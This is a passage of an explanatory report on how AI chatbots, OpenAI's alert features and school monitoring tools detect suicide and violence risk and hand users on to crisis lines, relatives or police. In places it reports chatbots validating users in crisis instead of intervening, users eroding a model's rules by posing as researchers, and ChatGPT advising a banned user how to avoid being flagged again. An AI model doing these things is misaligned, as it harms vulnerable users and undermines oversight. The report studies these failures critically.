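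The scoring rule may be enough to explain the gap between short and longer conversations. The judges graded only the final reply, so a model that gave the 988 number in its first reply but did not repeat it in its third got no credit. In 25 of the 120 conversations with several messages in the coded sample, the model had given a route to help earlier but not in its final reply. In another sample, the researchers gave credit for what the model had said at any point. That changed 193 of 1,500 verdicts from "not met" to "met" and nine the other way, a net gain of about 12 percentage points, compared with a gap of less than six between short and longer conversations.

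Whether the rule is fair depends on the conversation. A user can scroll up to find the crisis line's number, but someone who ignored it after a vague first message may need to see it again after describing a suicide plan.

Other evidence suggests that safety does decline over much longer conversations. In August 2025, after a family sued OpenAI over their son's death, the company said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in "common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones, according to WTTW News' *Study Says AI Chatbots Need to Fix Suicide Response* (2025). Mpathic, a company that AI developers pay for advice on such conversations, tested six models on 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that the models handled explicit risk fairly well and hints of it less well, and that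 Mpathic's co-founder says the models' advice tends to get worse as a conversation goes on.

One likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own replies. If those were warm and agreeable, the next one will probably be too, even when the user needs a firmer response. Saltz and Leibowicz add that companies train models partly on people's ratings, which favour agreeable answers, and that users can gradually get a model to break its rules, for instance by presenting their questions as research.

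Rein and colleagues also published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make a small Google model fail. They succeeded in 18, most often by getting it to validate what the user said in a crisis instead of intervening. Long conversations can therefore go badly wrong, but the testers were trying to cause failures, and nobody recorded when in the conversation each one happened. A cleaner test would put the same disclosure at the start of one conversation and after 40 harmless exchanges in another, then compare the replies.

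### Getting someone to make contact

A referral only helps if the user wants to use it. ResourceBot, a rule-based tool without generative AI, was designed to persuade people in the moment to use crisis resources. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, 2024) tested it on 74 American adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. Participants answered up to six short surveys a day on their phones for two weeks. ResourceBot opened when someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, at most once a day.

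ResourceBot checked that the person was in distress and offered services to call or text. It then asked what might stop them from using one and responded to the reason they gave. For example, someone who thought they could cope alone would see two short screens about that belief. Participants knew that the study team did not monitor their answers.

| What happened | Times |
|---|---|
| ResourceBot went to a participant (36 people in all) | 221 |
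| The participant opened and answered it | 192 |
| The participant confirmed being in distress | 122 |
| The participant chose services to call (19) or text (81) | 100 |
| The participant said they were very likely to use one | 6 |
| The participant reported using one an hour later | 0 |

Participants answered 165 of the surveys sent an hour later, and none reported contacting a crisis service. In 46% of the answers, they said they didn't think contacting one would help, and in 42% they said they had handled things on their own. A separate daily survey recorded three uses of some kind of help during the study, including one call to a crisis line.

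Zero in 165 is limited evidence because the answers came from at most 35 people, most of whom saw ResourceBot several times. By the calculation used earlier for Woebot, zero in 165 independent answers would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, but zero in 35 people is compatible with a rate of up to around 8%. The study also had no comparison group. About half of the prompts followed fairly low ratings of intent, when a crisis line may not have been necessary, although people with higher ratings were no more inclined to call.

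Koko, an online mental health service, got a better result from the same idea in 2019. It ran a randomised trial of a short automated message that addressed people's reasons for not contacting a crisis service. Coppersmith reports that the message was associated with a 23% increase in self-reported use of crisis services. If that is a relative increase, and 10 in 100 people would have made contact anyway, the message would have added about two more. That is worthwhile for such a cheap message, but most people in crisis would still not have made contact.

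Several differences might explain why ResourceBot did not repeat Koko's success. Koko's users were ordinary people online, whereas Coppersmith's participants were answering paid surveys. Many of these participants had already tried a crisis line and did not expect to use one again. The trial was also far larger, so it could detect an effect too small to show up among 36 people.

The answers to ResourceBot suggest that a chatbot could offer texting before calling, since participants chose text services about four times as often. It could also ask why the user does not want to make contact instead of repeating the number. In its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, the Jed Foundation, an American charity for young people's mental health, calls disclaimers and redirects insufficient. It asks for one-tap cards that reach parents, counsellors and crisis services, and for a friendly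 message 24 to 72 hours later. The charity points to earlier research in which similar follow-up messages reduced suicide attempts, but a message from a chatbot may not mean as much as one from a person.

### Who answers at 988

More than 200 local centres answer 988, with national centres as a backup. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the routing. A call goes first to a centre near the caller, then to a national centre if nobody answers within about two minutes. Texts and chats move on after about five minutes. The backup shortens the wait, but local counsellors know more about nearby clinics and crisis teams. Callers who ask for Spanish have no such backup and may wait longer.

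People who call a crisis line get an answer more reliably than people who text or chat. GAO found that the share of calls answered rose between July 2022 and September 2025, while the shares for texts and chats fluctuated. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) reports that a later GAO review found steady answer rates for calls and texts in fiscal year 2025. The average wait for calls was also steady, but average waits for texts and chats varied widely. The federal government set local centres a goal of answering more than 90% of texts and chats by September 2026.

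For calls, some states already do better than that. Local centres in Alabama answered 68% of contacts from within the state in July 2022 and 93% in June 2026, with an average wait of under a minute, according to the Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026). Published waiting times exclude the time before a person chooses a service from the menu, according to *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* by SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees 988.

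Chatbot users may well prefer to text a counsellor, as ResourceBot's participants did, but 988's waits are least predictable for texts. The number of texts grew by about 260% over the period GAO studied. 988 also still routes texts by the phone's area code, so a person who has moved but kept their old number may reach counsellors who know little about services in their new area. SAMHSA plans to switch to the texter's approximate location by April 2027.

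If chatbots became much better at persuading people to contact 988, the line might struggle to keep up. It received 19.1 million calls, texts and chats between July 2022 and September 2025, or just over 110,000 a week. OpenAI has estimated that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them live outside the United States, but if one in ten contacted 988, its workload would roughly double.

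Kelly Zuromski, who works at Crisis Text Line, told TIME that people have already contacted the service after learning about it from chatbots, according to UA.News. She added that it remains unclear how a chatbot should hand someone over responsibly or how well such recommendations work. Her colleague Margaret Meagher is encouraged that chatbots are sending people to crisis services, but says in the press release *Global Health Leaders Call for Suicide Prevention* (2026) that this is happening "without coordination, clinical standards, or resources". Neither of them says in these accounts how many people have arrived this way. Working out what share of users make contact would require that number and a count of how many users saw the referral.

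Answer rates and waiting times also cannot show whether a call helped. Among Coppersmith's participants, the 25 who had ever called a crisis line rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average, and the 16 who had texted one gave 1.2. All participants had recently had suicidal thoughts, so the study would have missed anyone whom a crisis line had helped to recover. Coppersmith also cites a national survey in which about 5% of people with serious distress, 23 people, had used 988. Only seven of them said they were very likely to use it again. This group is very small, and willingness to call again doesn't show whether the first call prevented an attempt.

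Counsellors at 988 can call the emergency services, and fear of this keeps some people from using crisis lines. Of the 74 ResourceBot participants, 17 gave not wanting the police as a reason for staying away. A warm handoff could increase that fear if a user believed the chatbot had already told the counsellor who and where they were. Asking permission first and showing the user what the chatbot will pass on would reduce the fear but might delay the handoff.

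### What the law and the industry ask for

California's SB 243 and New York's companion law both focus on detecting risk and referring users to help. SB 243 does this through the published protocol described earlier. New York's law requires a protocol that at least detects expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers users to services such as crisis hotlines, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026).

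Neither law appears to require a human reviewer, since neither state is among the three that mandate escalation beyond a referral. Including a phone number in the chatbot's reply seems to satisfy this part of either law, even if no user ever calls it.

From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That figure will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in crisis, that the detector had improved or that it was raising more false alarms. It also won't show how many users contacted the service they were referred to.

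The industry has not yet agreed on anything more demanding. In March 2026, Partnership on AI held a workshop at OpenAI's New York offices for more than 50 people, including AI company staff, clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The primer by Saltz and Leibowicz, which Partnership on AI released in May, lists the directions that emerged from the workshop, but formal recommendations are still to come.

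Participants wanted a shared benchmark, because each company currently measures its chatbot against its own criteria. They also wanted common guidance on what a chatbot should do before, during and after a crisis, and a trusted third party to store sensitive conversations for researchers to study. Other proposals were to set up a permanent advisory group and to involve people who have had suicidal thoughts in designing the solutions.

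They described the warm handoff as a core problem that remains "largely unsolved", but one on which shared standards could make quick progress. The difficulty is only partly technical. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* points out that some users would rather keep talking to the chatbot than be handed over. A company could offer those users a choice of a text counsellor, a call the next day or a person they already trust, and record which one they accept. If the crisis line gave each kind of referral its own number or link, it could count how many people arrived through each, and the company would not have to learn who they were.

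## Alerting relatives, parents or the police

Some people in crisis would rather hear from a friend than talk to a stranger on a crisis line. Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to name one person for OpenAI to alert if the user seems to be in danger. OpenAI also alerts the parents of some teenage users, and it reports users to the police if it thinks they may be about to hurt someone else. The people it contacts usually know far less about the conversation than the reviewer who decided to contact them.

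### How Trusted Contact works

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the user picks another adult as their trusted contact in the app's settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline or don't reply, the user can ask someone else.

Software monitors the user's conversations for signs of serious risk. If it finds any, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out first and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short alert by email, by text message or in the app.

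The warning gives users a chance to tell their friend in their own words. It also means that nobody reviews a conversation for this purpose in secret. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, no reviewer will read the conversation and no alert will go out unless ChatGPT has shown the warning. But users can remove their contact at any time, so someone who wants to keep a plan secret might do so during the review. The page does not explain whether this would stop the alert.

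The sample alert on the help page contains the user's name, a statement that they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern, and a suggestion to reach out. It includes nothing from the chat. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* reported that the alert's opening lines in May mentioned only that the user "may be going through a difficult time", and the contact had to open the details to learn that suicide had come up. Leaving suicide out of the opening lines protects the user's privacy if someone else sees the contact's phone, but a busy contact might not realise the message is urgent.

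Leaving out the chat protects the user's privacy but makes the alert harder to act on. A contact who lives three hours away has to decide whether to set off now or phone in the evening. Judging by the sample, they would get the same message whether the user had made an ambiguous remark or named a date. The reviewer knows which it was and could tell the contact how urgent the case seemed without quoting the chat.

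OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask plainly about suicide, offer to call a crisis line together and ring the emergency services if the danger is immediate. If they can't reach the user, they should try another way or ask someone else to check. OpenAI also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe. That is fair to a friend who has only agreed to receive a message, but it leaves nobody responsible for making sure someone reaches the user. Spring Health's clinicians, by contrast, keep trying when someone at immediate risk does not answer. OpenAI does not describe its staff checking whether the contact has seen the alert, and each user can name only one contact, so there is no second person to try.

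OpenAI's announcement and help pages do not state how many alerts were sent, how many were mistaken, how long reviews actually take, what happened to the users afterwards, or whether the reviewers are licensed. The feature's exact scope is also unclear. The May announcement referred to self-harm, while an August copy of the help page refers to suicide. Only the wording may have changed, or non-suicidal self-injury may no longer lead to an alert.

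Sophie Rottenberg died more than a year before the feature existed. By November 2024 she was set on hiding her suicidal thoughts, so she probably would not have named a contact then. She might have named one earlier, when she was using ChatGPT for everyday tasks. An opt-in feature is likely to reach more people who hide their distress if the company offers it before they are in crisis.

### What parents find out

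OpenAI introduced alerts for parents in September 2025. Either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation to link their accounts, and the other accepts it, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. The teenager can undo the link, but the parent is notified.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company may alert parents when its software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. Parents cannot read the conversations and receive only the information OpenAI thinks they need to keep their child safe. Reviewers also look for possible eating-disorder behaviour, according to Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT*, an Italian news article. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified parents if it deactivates their child's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement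 Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI automatically moves users to this version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. But parents receive alerts only if they have created an account and linked it to their child's, as Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* points out. The alerts therefore miss teenagers who would refuse to link accounts or whose parents don't know they use ChatGPT.

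Linking the accounts may not be enough either. When Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's alerts in 2025, they often arrived more than 24 hours after the conversation. It tested ChatGPT again in 2026 with more than 4,000 prompts, before and after the launch of the teenage version, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* describes the results. Researchers posing as teenagers spent up to an hour discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on new accounts linked to a parent's, and none of these conversations produced an alert. Older accounts with weeks of similar conversations eventually produced alerts.

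Outsiders can see only whether an alert arrives, so the test could not show why the new accounts produced none. The software may look for a pattern over several conversations. That would help it avoid alerts over a single dark joke and detect a slow decline, but it would tend to miss a teenager who first mentions suicide when they are in most danger. Or the software may have flagged the conversations and the reviewers decided against an alert, perhaps because an account with no homework questions or small talk looked like a test. OpenAI could settle this by checking its records for the test accounts.

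Using adult accounts, the same researchers repeatedly told ChatGPT that they were 13, but it did not move them to the teenage version. OpenAI has since said it has strengthened its age prediction, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.

### When OpenAI reports a user to the police

In its April 2026 post, OpenAI says it responds to self-harm with crisis resources, encouragement to seek help and, in the most serious cases, advice to contact the emergency services. The company says it notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Trained staff first read the flagged messages and the surrounding conversation. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a more thorough investigation using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with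 difficult cases.

| | Trusted Contact | Alert to a parent | Report to the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | The adult user | Parent and teenager together | OpenAI alone |
| What triggers it | Talk of suicide that may be serious | Signs of acute distress, or a ban over violence | An imminent and credible risk to others |
| What the recipient gets | A short notice without chat content | Limited information, without access to the chats | Not specified; may include the user's messages |
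| Whether the user can opt out | Yes | Yes, but the parent hears about it | No |

There is a reasonable case for treating the risk of an attack on others differently from the risk of suicide. A chatbot can offer help to a suicidal user, who is free to accept it, whereas the possible victim of an attack has no say in the chat and may not know they are in danger. Sending the police to suicidal users would also involve far more people. OpenAI made just over 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, or roughly 15 a week. About 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and reporting even one in a thousand of them would mean about 1,200 reports a week.

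Police can also request information themselves. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) may release a user's data if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. That could presumably include a missing user who is suicidal. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. These are separate from the cases it reports on its own initiative.

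OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. But Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company has not said how many led to an arrest, which countries they went to or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI's first regular report on community safety is due in early 2027, and the company has not promised to include these details.

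One of the two news stories that OpenAI linked to as evidence concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Investigators accused him of having chats over two months in which he discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

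His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the investigators had less context than OpenAI's reviewers, since the replies could show whether he was writing a story or whether the chatbot had encouraged him. The referral may have saved a child's life or put a man in jail for something he was never going to do. His case is poor evidence about the 200 referrals because, judging by the dates, he was arrested around 20 June, before the quarter began.

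### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, then five students and an educator at the secondary school, before killing herself. OpenAI confirmed that it had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, 2026).

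In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's head of global policy said that software detected the shooter's account, and human reviewers assessed whether it broke the rules and whether to report it (O’Leary, 2026). The company decided not to report it because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". About a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*.

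The province of British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in September 2026. Like the survivors and victims' relatives, they claim that the company overruled reviewers who recommended a report. Bereziuk's *Canadian province files lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* reports that the province and board also claim the reviewers had found a "credible, specific risk of harm to others". These claims don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's account, because a risk can be credible and specific without being imminent. If the allegations are true, both the software and the reviewers detected the danger, but OpenAI didn't tell the police because of its reporting threshold.

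OpenAI said that it avoided reporting too readily because of privacy concerns and because an unannounced police visit can be distressing, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). Castanet reports that police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. Officers who knew the household might have inferred more from a report about gun violence than OpenAI's staff could. But those visits had not prevented the attack, and a report in June might have led only to another visit.

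O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for reporting accounts to the police, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would report the same account today. She wrote that work on the criteria had begun several months earlier. OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the date of the change. If the change came before the attack, reviewing recently banned accounts again might have alerted the police to this one in time. O'Leary does not mention any such review.

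After the ban, Van Rootselaar used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who returned, but found this account only after her name became public. Mark Follman of the magazine Mother Jones has read large parts of both accounts. On the second, ChatGPT explained why the first had been flagged and advised her on how to avoid being flagged again, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*. OpenAI has not told Follman whether its software ever flagged the second account. When OpenAI banned her without reporting her, it closed the account its staff were watching, and she could continue on one they may not have seen at the time.

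Follman also found images of self-harm in the accounts. Someone who is a danger to others may be suicidal too, so a company that handles the two risks separately needs reviewers who look for both. In June 2025, OpenAI had neither parental alerts nor Trusted Contact, so it had few options between banning a user and alerting the police.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the police (Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*). In March, British Columbia's premier had called for a law requiring AI companies to report such dangers. In September, the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (iNFOnews.ca, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Sharon Polsky, who leads the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questions how far private companies "should be compelled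 to work on behalf of the state" (quoted in BetaKit, *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*).

A reporting law would take the decision away from a company worried about its reputation. But if it punished companies only for failing to report, they would have good reason to report almost anything. Choosing a sensible threshold requires knowing how many people had accounts that looked like Van Rootselaar's but never attacked anyone. If one in ten of the users with such accounts attacked someone, few people would object to police visiting all of them. If only one in 10,000 did, the police would visit 9,999 people who were not going to attack anyone, and might have little time left for the one who was. OpenAI could at least publish how many accounts it banned.

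### When an alert does harm

A mistaken alert to a friend may only lead to an awkward phone call, but it can also irreversibly reveal something private. For example, the user may have suicidal thoughts but be in no immediate danger, and may have chosen to discuss them with a therapist instead of the friend. ChatGPT's warning helps a little because the user can explain before the alert arrives.

A teenager may be suicidal because a parent hits them, and alerting that parent could start another beating. At Sonar, a person can decide not to call a parent in such a case. OpenAI's April post does not mention a similar exception, and the company's reviewers may not know about the violence unless the teenager has described it in the chat. Adults can choose someone safe as their contact, but a controlling partner might insist on being chosen. Leaving chat content out of the alert matters most for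 these users, because the partner would not learn what they had written about the relationship.

A police visit carries more risk than alerting relatives or parents. Officers who have heard that someone is planning an attack will arrive expecting violence, and a frightened or confused person may not respond as they want. If the report was wrong, the user has no easy way to correct it, since the police may not have the whole conversation. A reviewer can reduce this risk by telling the police which parts of the report are uncertain and by including the chatbot's messages.

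### Saying less to a chatbot that may report you

People may also say less to avoid triggering alerts. Fear of being committed to hospital may have kept Sophie Rottenberg from confiding in her therapist, and nearly a quarter of the ResourceBot participants cited not wanting the police involved as a reason to avoid crisis lines. But their answers were about crisis lines, not chatbots, and what people say would deter them may differ from what they do. In the Tumbler Ridge case, Van Rootselaar kept talking to ChatGPT about violence after her ban and learned how to avoid setting off its detectors.

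If a user hides a suicide plan from ChatGPT, it won't alert anyone, and it also won't give the user the crisis number or encourage them to call someone. Suppose 100 users would tell a private chatbot about a plan, but half of them would keep quiet if it could alert a relative. The alerts would have to do enough good for the other 50 to outweigh what the silent 50 lost. If only five kept quiet, the alerts would be much easier to justify.

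OpenAI could estimate the real number by inviting a random half of its adult users to set up Trusted Contact now and the other half three months later. Fewer flagged conversations among those invited first could mean that they felt better or that they were hiding more, so the company would also need to ask both groups, in an anonymous survey, whether they had recently had suicidal thoughts and whether they had kept them from ChatGPT. The comparison would have to include people who ignored the invitation, since those who name a contact are probably more open to begin with.

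Consent in advance should make people less likely to hold back. Someone who has chosen a sister as their contact, talked to her about it and knows she will not see the chats has less to fear than someone who suspects any message might bring a stranger to the door. The warning before each review strengthens that consent, because the user learns that an alert is possible while they can still talk to the sister themselves. But a person may agree to an alert when they are well and feel betrayed by it in a crisis, and a teenager who links accounts because a parent insists has hardly consented.

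Consent cannot justify a police referral in the same way, because nobody planning an attack would agree to one and the threatened person needs protection regardless. But a company can tell users clearly that threats to others may go to the police and, if this is its policy, that suicidal thoughts will not. Users who are a danger only to themselves would then have less reason to keep quiet. The promise would be hardest to keep for someone like Van Rootselaar, whose accounts contained both threats to others and suicidal thoughts.

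## What teachers and schools see of student chats

Students who use their school's chatbot usually can't choose who hears about a worrying message, whereas adults who use ChatGPT can decide whether to name a trusted contact. The school and the company make that decision for students. Teachers can often read entire conversations with classroom chatbots, which help with lessons and homework. Schools also buy support chatbots such as Alongside, where students talk about stress or friendships. Staff see much less of those conversations unless the software detects a risk.

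### What the classroom dashboards show

Khanmigo is an AI tutor from Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons. SchoolAI and MagicSchool let teachers set up chatbots for their classes. The table draws on Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?*, SchoolAI's *Student Safety*, MagicSchool's *Student Moderations*, other pages from these organizations, and a school district's training page, *Learn how to use MagicSchool with students*.

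| | Khanmigo | SchoolAI | MagicSchool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | Yes, in each student's chat history | Yes, on a dashboard called Mission Control | Yes, on the dashboard for each class's "room" |
| Summaries | None described | Written by AI | A quick summary of each student's interests |
| How alerts arrive | Automatic email and a notification on the site | Live on the dashboard, and by email | On the dashboard, and by email if the district sets this up |
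| Who gets them | The teacher who set the work, or the main teachers of all the student's synced classes | The teacher who started the session | The teacher, and staff chosen by the district |
| Who else can get them | Listed administrators, for serious cases only | Other teachers, administrators or any email address | Separate recipients for each school |
| Nights and holidays | Monitoring continues; no staff cover described | Some customers can restrict one chatbot to set hours | Rooms can stay open, and alerts still go out |

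In Khanmigo, a student's message unrelated to an assignment can trigger an email to all of the student's main teachers, perhaps six people at a secondary school. Each might assume that another has dealt with it. Co-teachers, who share a class with its main teacher, get no alert.

Khanmigo's emails to teachers look the same whether a student has sworn or threatened to hurt themselves. Emails to administrators do label serious cases, so Khan Academy could presumably label them in teachers' emails too. But administrators receive alerts only if someone has added them to a list, which is empty by default according to Khan Academy's *How are administrators alerted to moderated Khanmigo chats?* A district that never opens this setting may wrongly think its administrators are receiving alerts.

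MagicSchool separates "Urgent" alerts from "Flagged" ones, which cover matters such as cheating, spam and off-topic chat. Urgent alerts include threats of violence, hopelessness, thoughts of self-harm, and past self-harm, even if the student is describing their recovery. Someone must therefore open the conversation to tell whether a student is in danger now or stopped harming themselves a year ago.

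MagicSchool says its software considers the assignment and the earlier conversation, so it should not raise an alert when a student analyses self-harm in a novel. Anthropic's Claude Haiku model does this checking. In an interview with Anthropic, a MagicSchool employee said the company's previous filters had raised false alarms and missed cases. That explains why the company changed its filter, but it isn't evidence of how well the new one works.

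SchoolAI deliberately flags too much, and tells teachers that some alerts will be harmless. This is sensible if teachers have time to check the alerts. Teachers can also pause a SchoolAI chat, and MagicSchool lets them remove a student from the room. Either could feel like a punishment to a student who has just confided something, unless the teacher talks to them straight away.

### When nobody is at school

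If a teacher leaves a MagicSchool room open, students can use it at any hour. An alert at 11 p.m. goes to the usual people, who may be asleep. During the summer holidays, an alert could go unread in a teacher's inbox for weeks. MagicSchool leaves the response to each alert to the district's procedures.

SchoolAI lets some customers limit its Sidekick chatbot to set hours, such as 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., so that students use it only when staff can respond. This avoids unread alerts, but a student upset at 10 p.m. may use ChatGPT on their own phone, where the school won't see the chat.

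Companies that scan students' school accounts more often provide overnight coverage. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 such companies. Twelve advertised round-the-clock monitoring outside school, and ten advertised company staff on call after hours to help schools with alerts. One Missouri district, described in GoGuardian's *Beacon's Role in Saving Lives in Neosho Schools*, turned off ordinary alerts after hours and relied on the company's round-the-clock service to report emergencies. A classroom chatbot company could offer the same arrangement, or close its rooms whenever the school has nobody on duty.

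### How Alongside reaches a counsellor

Alongside sends serious disclosures to a school's counselling team without relying on a class teacher to notice them. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked in the first half of 2024. Software screened everything students typed for signs of self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, abuse or harassment. When it found a possible risk, the chatbot told the student it was concerned they were at risk of serious harm and asked whether that was right.

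If the student said yes, they chose one of four explanations: they were thinking of hurting themselves, they were thinking of hurting someone else, they feared someone would hurt them, or another person needed help. The chatbot then asked questions to judge how severe the danger was, directed the student to a hotline such as 988 and helped them write a safety plan. Meanwhile, the system emailed and texted school staff with the student's message and answers.

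If a student denied being at risk, a member of Alongside's clinical team read the chat within 24 hours to check that it was a false alarm. This was only partial protection, because the review could come too late for a student hiding a plan for that evening. For students who said they were at risk, the delay depended on who at the school read the text message. Alongside may have become faster since then. In Common Sense Media's 2026 tests, Alongside staff phoned a guardian within 15 minutes.

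In the trial protocol for Neolth, another support app for schools, *A Digital Mental Health Solution to Improve Social, Emotional, and Learning Skills*, study clinicians were to check each flag and notify the school if necessary, all within about 30 minutes. This would spare school staff many false alarms, though the 30 minutes was planned, not measured. According to *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing* (Prothero, 2026), some schools that buy Wysa's youth app can get an alert when a student taps through to a crisis line. That alert isn't sent if the student reads the number but does nothing.

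Alongside tells students that their chats are confidential unless they reveal a risk of harm, abuse or harassment. Students can send their counsellor a message or a summary of a chat. They may therefore confide more in Alongside than in a classroom chatbot whose transcripts their teacher can read. The app disables the chat for anyone who sends more than 60 messages in under three hours. A frightened student typing one line at a time could reach that limit in the middle of a crisis.

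Prothero reports that Alongside struggled to recognise eating disorders in the 2026 assessment, and that the company says it has since improved how it escalates them.

The evidence that Alongside helps students is weak. Cohen and colleagues' finding of lower distress after one month is based on 43 of the 1,356 students at five schools who agreed to share their data. The study had no comparison group. The students who started with the most distress improved, but people who join a service at a bad time often feel better later anyway. Generative AI played only a small part in the version the students used, adding sympathetic remarks to the chats. The main outcome was distress, so the results do not show whether counsellors received the alerts in time or whether the alerts helped anyone.

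### What happened when schools scanned students' accounts

Schools have far more experience with software such as Gaggle and GoGuardian Beacon, which looks for signs of danger in what students write and search for on school accounts or devices. *Beyond the Classroom*, a law journal article on Gaggle, describes a filter that compares students' writing with a list of words about self-harm, violence, bullying, drugs and profanity. Human moderators review what the filter flags and can pass it to school administrators or, in severe cases, to the police. If a threat is imminent, they contact administrators immediately.

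Accounts of Gaggle's moderators conflict. Gaggle says that trained safety professionals remove false alarms before schools see them, while a lawsuit in Lawrence, Kansas, alleges that it outsources the work to contractors, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the companies without a human review team, but they relied on companies' websites and may have missed a team that Gaggle did not describe there.

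Some of the best public figures on false alarms come from records released by the Lawrence school district, which the Associated Press analyzed in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. In one case, staff called photography students to the principal's office over suspected nudity in their photos, which the students disproved with copies. One student said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

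If human moderators screened these alerts first, as Gaggle says, two-thirds were false even after screening. Officials still took roughly 400 seriously, and the district says the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. But the figures cover everything Gaggle flags, so they don't show how accurate it is on suicide alone, and they leave out the students it missed. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district has since replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods.

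Even a correct alert can lead to harm. Lurye reports that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts to the school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases over four years, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these may have saved a life, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic. It is not possible to tell from these figures how many of the 72 cases needed one.

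In Tennessee, Gaggle flagged an offensive joke that a 13-year-old girl made to her friends in an online chat. Police arrested her that morning, and she spent the night in a cell. Her mother says the context showed that the joke was not a threat. A state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, so better software might not have protected her unless it had ignored the message. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the joke as a "teachable moment".

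### Did the alerts save lives?

Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) claims that the company helped save 1,088 students' lives in the 2024–25 school year, when it made 26,855 emergency phone calls. Nobody can observe what would have happened to those students without a call, so a count of lives saved depends on someone's judgement of each case.

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a preprint, compares suicide data from 2018 to 2022 for 65 American counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 without it. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average youth suicide rate was 26.4% lower in the counties that used Beacon, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

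The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares how much the rate changed in each group:

estimated effect = (change in counties with Beacon) − (change in counties without Beacon)

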